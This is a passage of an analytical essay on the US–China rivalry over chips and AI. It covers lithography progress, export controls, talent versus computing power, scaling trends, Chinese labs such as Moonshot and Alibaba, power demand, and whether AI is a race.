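In July 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines, as Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). They are a real advance on SMEE's old machines, but James gives a target of only five a year, against 130 for ASML. China does far better in etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material), where its toolmakers have become large sellers.

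EUV is further off. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of it was Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production and named power and long-term stability as the main problems. Kürz said that EUV pays off for chipmakers at 125 wafers an hour or more, and ASML needed about 250 watts to reach that speed. If speed is proportional to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would process seven or eight wafers an hour, slightly fewer than the ten that Kürz gave for EUV machines in 2014. ASML's customers began mass production about five years after that. Three years would therefore be very fast, and five would match ASML, which had Zeiss mirrors that China lacks. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) was also sceptical of Chinese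 claims of a breakthrough.

The easiest way to measure the gap in foundries, which make chips for other companies, is to compare when TSMC and SMIC first mass-produced each generation of chips.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm (phone chips) | 2018 | 2023 | 5 |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |

These dates make SMIC look somewhat closer to TSMC than it is, because its 5-nanometre-class chips are less dense than TSMC's and cost more to make without EUV. Still, the gap has hardly changed in over a decade, which fits Miller's estimate of five to six years. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025. If SMIC has a comparable 3-nanometre process by early 2028, it will have kept pace again. That seems unlikely without EUV, but SMIC's 5-nanometre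 process once seemed unlikely for the same reason.

The gap is larger for AI chips, because so many of them are needed. Huawei's roadmap for 2026 included a chip that does a million billion calculations a second at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about 4.5 times as many. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system has 384 and delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack from the same period, but uses roughly four times the electricity. China has the power stations for that, but chips are scarcer. According to TBPN Digest, some of the chips in Huawei's systems came from Taiwan's TSMC, through shell companies that obtained several million for Huawei before the scheme was shut down in 2024.

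### Do export controls slow China down?

The Dutch government has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The United States added Huawei to its list of restricted companies in 2019, during a first round of controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes that round as aimed mostly at particular firms. In October 2022 Washington extended its controls to cover advanced chips and chipmaking equipment sold anywhere in China, a step that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls an attempt to throttle the country's AI ambitions. Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

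The best evidence that the controls work is how little AI computing power Huawei is expected to produce. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. He estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On those figures, Huawei can improve every year and still fall further behind, because it lacks Nvidia's access to TSMC's EUV lines. Lithography, where foreign governments have been strictest, also remains one of China's weakest areas, according to CSET's *Export controls*.

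The opposing case is that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Before 2019, Chinese chip factories had good reason to buy the best foreign machines, so domestic suppliers had few chances to find and fix faults in their own equipment. Once foreign supply became unreliable, the factories had to work with domestic suppliers. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the controls accelerated Huawei's innovation while costing American companies sales, and that the US government underestimated how far Beijing would support the company. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) describes the new machines as a possible start to a second semiconductor supply chain.

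Both views have a good deal of truth in them. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, as the 2014 fund shows, but the controls probably sped up its toolmakers while leaving China with fewer and worse AI chips in the meantime. The steady gap in the table suggests that the controls have so far limited how many good chips SMIC can make more than which generation it can make. For the United States, a Chinese shortage now is worth a stronger competitor later if the next three to five years matter most for AI, but it may not be if the rivalry lasts for decades.

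Neither Burja nor the firm appears to have taken a side on export controls. His 2024 objection to locking down American AI laboratories was about secrecy at home, so it does not imply that he opposes export controls. The idea of a tradition of knowledge can support arguments for or against the controls, since denying machines to China keeps a rival away from ASML's skill but also forces Chinese engineers to develop their own.

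It does suggest that governments should pay more attention to people than to blueprints. The October 2022 rules partly did this by barring Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and some American engineers stopped work within days. But Chinese-born engineers who had left ASML reportedly built the Shenzhen prototype, and a rule about Americans does not cover most of them.

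## AI companies, talent and the rivalry between the United States and China

Bismarck Analysis makes much the same argument about people in its work on AI. Its central claim, from December 2025, is that elite mathematical and computing talent is the "prime input" to AI progress. The firm thinks the scaling hypothesis, the view that more computing power and data are enough to keep improving AI, gives too little weight to this talent. Its series *AI 2026: The Global State of Play* covers the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), the French company Mistral, Google, Microsoft, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and data centres on the American power grid. The firm has also published a brief on Chinese science.

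The free summaries of these briefs give the subjects but little of the reasoning, so readers have to judge the claim mostly on outside evidence. Burja's own emphasis is somewhat different. In *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution* (2026), a podcast interview, he said AI would probably need at least 100 times as much computing power. A later brief covers "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, and its summary on Reletter calls "commodity compute" the key to research breakthroughs. This conflicts with the claim that talent is the prime input, although progress could depend on both talent and chips.

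### Talent or computing power?

AI companies pay as if a few people matter enormously. Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025, which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed extensively in his newsletter, including in *AI #122* (2025). Mathematicians are in demand too. Some are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and mathematical start-ups, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

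But we should also expect high pay if computing power is the larger input. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes that computing 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year. A company that spends more on chips should therefore be willing to pay more to the people who use them.

A better measure is how much new ideas reduce the computing power needed for a given model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that new training techniques and better data cut this about threefold each year. If a leading developer also uses four times as much computing power each year, its effective computing power grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, ideas supply 44% of the growth (ln 3 / ln 12) and hardware 56%. So the firm is right that hardware is far from the only source of growth, but "prime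 input" looks too strong. Researchers also find many of their ideas by running experiments on thousands of chips, so some of the 44% depends on hardware too.

Laboratories with famous researchers and relatively little hardware come closest to a direct test. The obvious example is Safe Superintelligence, the company of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) describes how he divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. This is close to the firm's view. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sutskever soon qualified it, saying that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, but FutureSearch found that it had released no models, papers or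 products. Thinking Machines Lab, another company founded by well-known OpenAI alumni, had released models by October 2026, but they were far from the frontier.

Mistral, similarly, has not caught up with the leading American companies, although its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta and France trains superb mathematicians. It now also sells computing power, and says it built this cloud business in less than a year. All three companies have plenty of what the firm calls the prime input, but none has a leading public model. Three companies are a small sample, though, and Sutskever may have made great progress in secret.

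Meta had the opposite problem. It owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model was a disappointment. Mark Zuckerberg then spent heavily to hire researchers. I think talent and computing power are complements, and whichever is scarcer will seem like the main input. A rich American company can usually buy or rent more chips, so it notices the shortage of good researchers.

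### Faster progress and automated research

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as developers add computing power. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is computing power, E is the error that no model can remove, and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains, so each one reduces the loss by less than the one before.

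OpenAI's recent models have improved much faster than that. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR used OpenAI's published data to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Hardware alone could hardly explain this. If the earlier progress had come entirely from using four times as much computing power each year, a sevenfold acceleration would require multiplying computing power by at least 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year.

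So something besides scale changed, which counts against the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis. The change might have been better training methods, which would favour the firm's claim, or better data. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code of a similar kind could have lowered that loss without an equal improvement elsewhere. Even if new methods were responsible, people may not have found all of them.

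OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Spending on that scale suggests that computing power accounts for a good deal of what the firm attributes to talent.

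But partial automation can make the best researchers more valuable. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and AI does 90 hours' worth almost instantly. A researcher can then direct ten projects in the time one used to take, so good judgement about which projects to try affects ten times as much work. Fortune (2026) describes something like this in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster said they advanced rapidly from mid-August with the help of several AI models. They were extending an approach that two other mathematicians had pioneered, so human insight still mattered a great deal.

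Buckmaster compared the experience to Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, a comparison that counts against the talent claim. For some years after 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but eventually the human had nothing to add. If AI learns to choose research problems as well as it solves them, a company will be able to get more talent by running more copies of the AI, and computing power will be the main input after all.

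### The Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too few chips, so they offer another way to compare the importance of talent and chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the United States' advantage at roughly tenfold in computing power and its lead in models at about seven months. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

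If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, as in the example above, a laboratory with equally good methods but a tenth of the hardware would be about 11 months behind (ln 10 / ln 12 of a year). The actual gap is smaller, perhaps because Chinese developers are more efficient or because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation). The comparison is rough, since a national total does not show how much hardware each model uses. But it suggests that Chinese researchers are about as good as American ones, and that chips explain most of the American lead.

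Burja said that if ASML had been allowed to sell its EUV machines to China in 2018, the United States would have no advantage in AI, and he called the decision to block the sale surprisingly good. So he supports at least the best-known export control, though he has not made a general case for such controls. He probably exaggerates the ban's effect, because Chinese chipmakers would have needed years to learn to use the machines well. But his claim implies that talent does not explain the American lead, since it attributes the whole lead to one ban on machinery.

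China has a strong supply of talent. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) notes that Tsinghua University's elite "Yao class" has produced leading figures in universities, large companies and start-ups. Beijing seems to regard such people as a strategic resource. According to the National Security Policy Center (2026), senior AI researchers and executives must now tell the government when they want to travel abroad. The center warns that this rule could discourage young Chinese researchers overseas from coming home.

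Moonshot has done very well. In July 2026 its open-weight model Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the testing site Arena's ranking of text models and cost much less to use, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw K3 as evidence of the limits of chip controls. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reported that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. Burja's firm chose a good company to study, but choosing Moonshot did not amount to forecasting its success.

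Alibaba's Qwen models are widely distributed. Fortune (2026) reported three billion downloads, but the number of users may be much lower because one developer's automated system can download the same model many times. In November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Giving models away helps a company that is behind win over developers, but it means losing revenue once the company has a model that customers would pay for. If Alibaba's decision is the start of a trend, the best Chinese models may not stay open for long.

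### Electricity and the industrial build-out

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at peak demand. At current efficiency, Burja's hundredfold increase in computing power would need nearly 3,000 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all American power stations. If new chips did ten times as much work per watt, it would need about 300 gigawatts, which is still an enormous amount to build. Burja thinks present-day industry could manage roughly one tenfold increase, and that a second would take something like orbital data centres, fusion power or construction robots.

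In the meantime he expects data centres to burn much more natural gas, because they need power faster than the grid can supply it. He dismisses complaints about their water use and finds it odd that environmentalists do not concentrate on carbon emissions. Stanford HAI warns that one OpenAI model's annual water use may exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people. At two litres a day each, those people drink about nine billion litres a year, far less than the trillions used by California's almond orchards.

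China is better placed to supply the electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Alibaba alone is aiming for 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to DIGITIMES (2026). Burja expects small modular nuclear reactors to work within about ten years, but thinks China may build them first because its engineers have so much recent practice. This is his idea of a living tradition of knowledge applied to power stations, and it is more convincing than simply comparing budgets.

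Burja's boldest economic forecast is that the boom could give the Netherlands, ASML's home, 10% growth in a year. This is very unlikely, because the Dutch economy produces roughly €1.2 trillion a year and would have to add about €120 billion, almost four times ASML's sales in 2025. Burja recommended ASML, Zeiss and gas suppliers in the same conversation. He also said that his investments largely follow the firm's favourable conclusions about companies, so he may have a financial interest that matters to investors weighing his recommendations.

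### Who controls the companies?

In his 2020 essay, Burja treated technology companies largely as tools of states, because their hardware and staff are always in some government's territory. The firm's briefs and his 2026 interview treat founders as independent actors with their own strategies. In the interview, he called Elon Musk and Sam Altman live players and said that somebody at Anthropic must be one too. He thought that beliefs about the future of humanity, as well as profit, explained much of what these companies did.

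In the interview, Burja also reverses his old argument about hardware. He now says that dependence on a long supply chain spreads power, because TSMC has leverage over Nvidia, Nvidia over Anthropic, and the US government over ASML. No single company or state can act entirely alone. This improves on the 2020 version, which neglected the rivalry between governments. But powerful organizations can restrain one another without giving ordinary people much say.

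Another of the firm's briefs covers Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, whose case shows how little independence a founder may have. When Chinese authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group in November 2020, many people assumed they were punishing its outspoken co-founder, Jack Ma. Pony Ma was quiet and compliant, and he kept his company. But the crackdown spread to almost the whole industry, so in the nine months after the listing was stopped he lost more paper wealth than Jack Ma, as TechCentral reported.

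American companies have more room to bargain. Their commitments under the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. If a company misses these deadlines and nothing happens to it, the accord will have been mostly a public promise.

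The US government can also be much more forceful. Fortune mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. In both countries, founders decide what to build and how to compete, while the state can step in when it thinks the stakes are high enough. The main difference is that an American founder can sue, lobby Congress or wait for the next election. Burja's two accounts are consistent if founders are independent in ordinary business and much less so in a confrontation with their own government.

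### Is it a race?

Many American executives describe AI as a race that the United States must win. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published an advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a broader campaign in advertisements and industry papers, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using the Chinese threat to argue against safety regulation. Describing AI as a race helps these companies win contracts and avoid rules, which is a good reason to check their claims but does not make them false.

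Burja thinks that AI chief executives have softened their language about China, moving from talk of a desperate race to describing Chinese models as interesting but still behind. He suggests that they were trying to reassure investors who are wary of technology. The same companies could still sound alarmed when they speak to legislators. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they took Chinese competition seriously.

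The stronger objection is that the two countries want different things. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast with the researchers Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. It also says Beijing has a strong incentive to build a self-reliant chip industry. The contest can look like self-defense to people in China. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, traces an American campaign against Chinese technology back to the first restrictions on Huawei.

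*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that almost no state can supply all the chips, models and data centres it needs, so governments can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. "Race" is therefore the wrong word for most countries other than the United States and China. The paper's argument fits the firm's interest in bottlenecks such as ASML better than a ranking of national champions would.

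Between the United States and China, the answer depends mainly on how much advantage a short lead gives. If AI soon does most AI research, a seven-month lead could grow quickly, and the country in front might gain a lasting military advantage. If progress is more gradual, each country will copy the other's methods within a year, and the one that uses AI more widely may gain more. The acceleration in OpenAI's data makes the first possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. But even if the race is real, it doesn't follow that going faster is wise. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the argument that America can't slow down because China won't. Whether he is right depends on whether the two governments could agree on limits and check that each was keeping them.

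Burja has not called for a pause, but he takes the risks of AI seriously. He put the odds that present-day civilization reaches "the singularity", a period of runaway technological progress, at about 30%. The other 70% includes the political decay and loss of knowledge that ended earlier civilizations, as well as catastrophic misuse of early AI, such as an attack that destroys something modern society can't do without. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He also criticized Anthropic's reasoning that good people should build AI before bad people do, because "everyone thinks they're the good people". The same criticism applies to governments that want to win an AI race.

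In the same interview he considered what would happen if a discovery made AI ten or fifty times better without special hardware. A few people could then build an extremely powerful system without TSMC, Nvidia or the power companies, and Burja doubts that most people could stay sane in that position. He finds the scaling hypothesis reassuring because scaling keeps a large part of society involved. It is less reassuring if his firm is right that exceptional talent matters more than scale.
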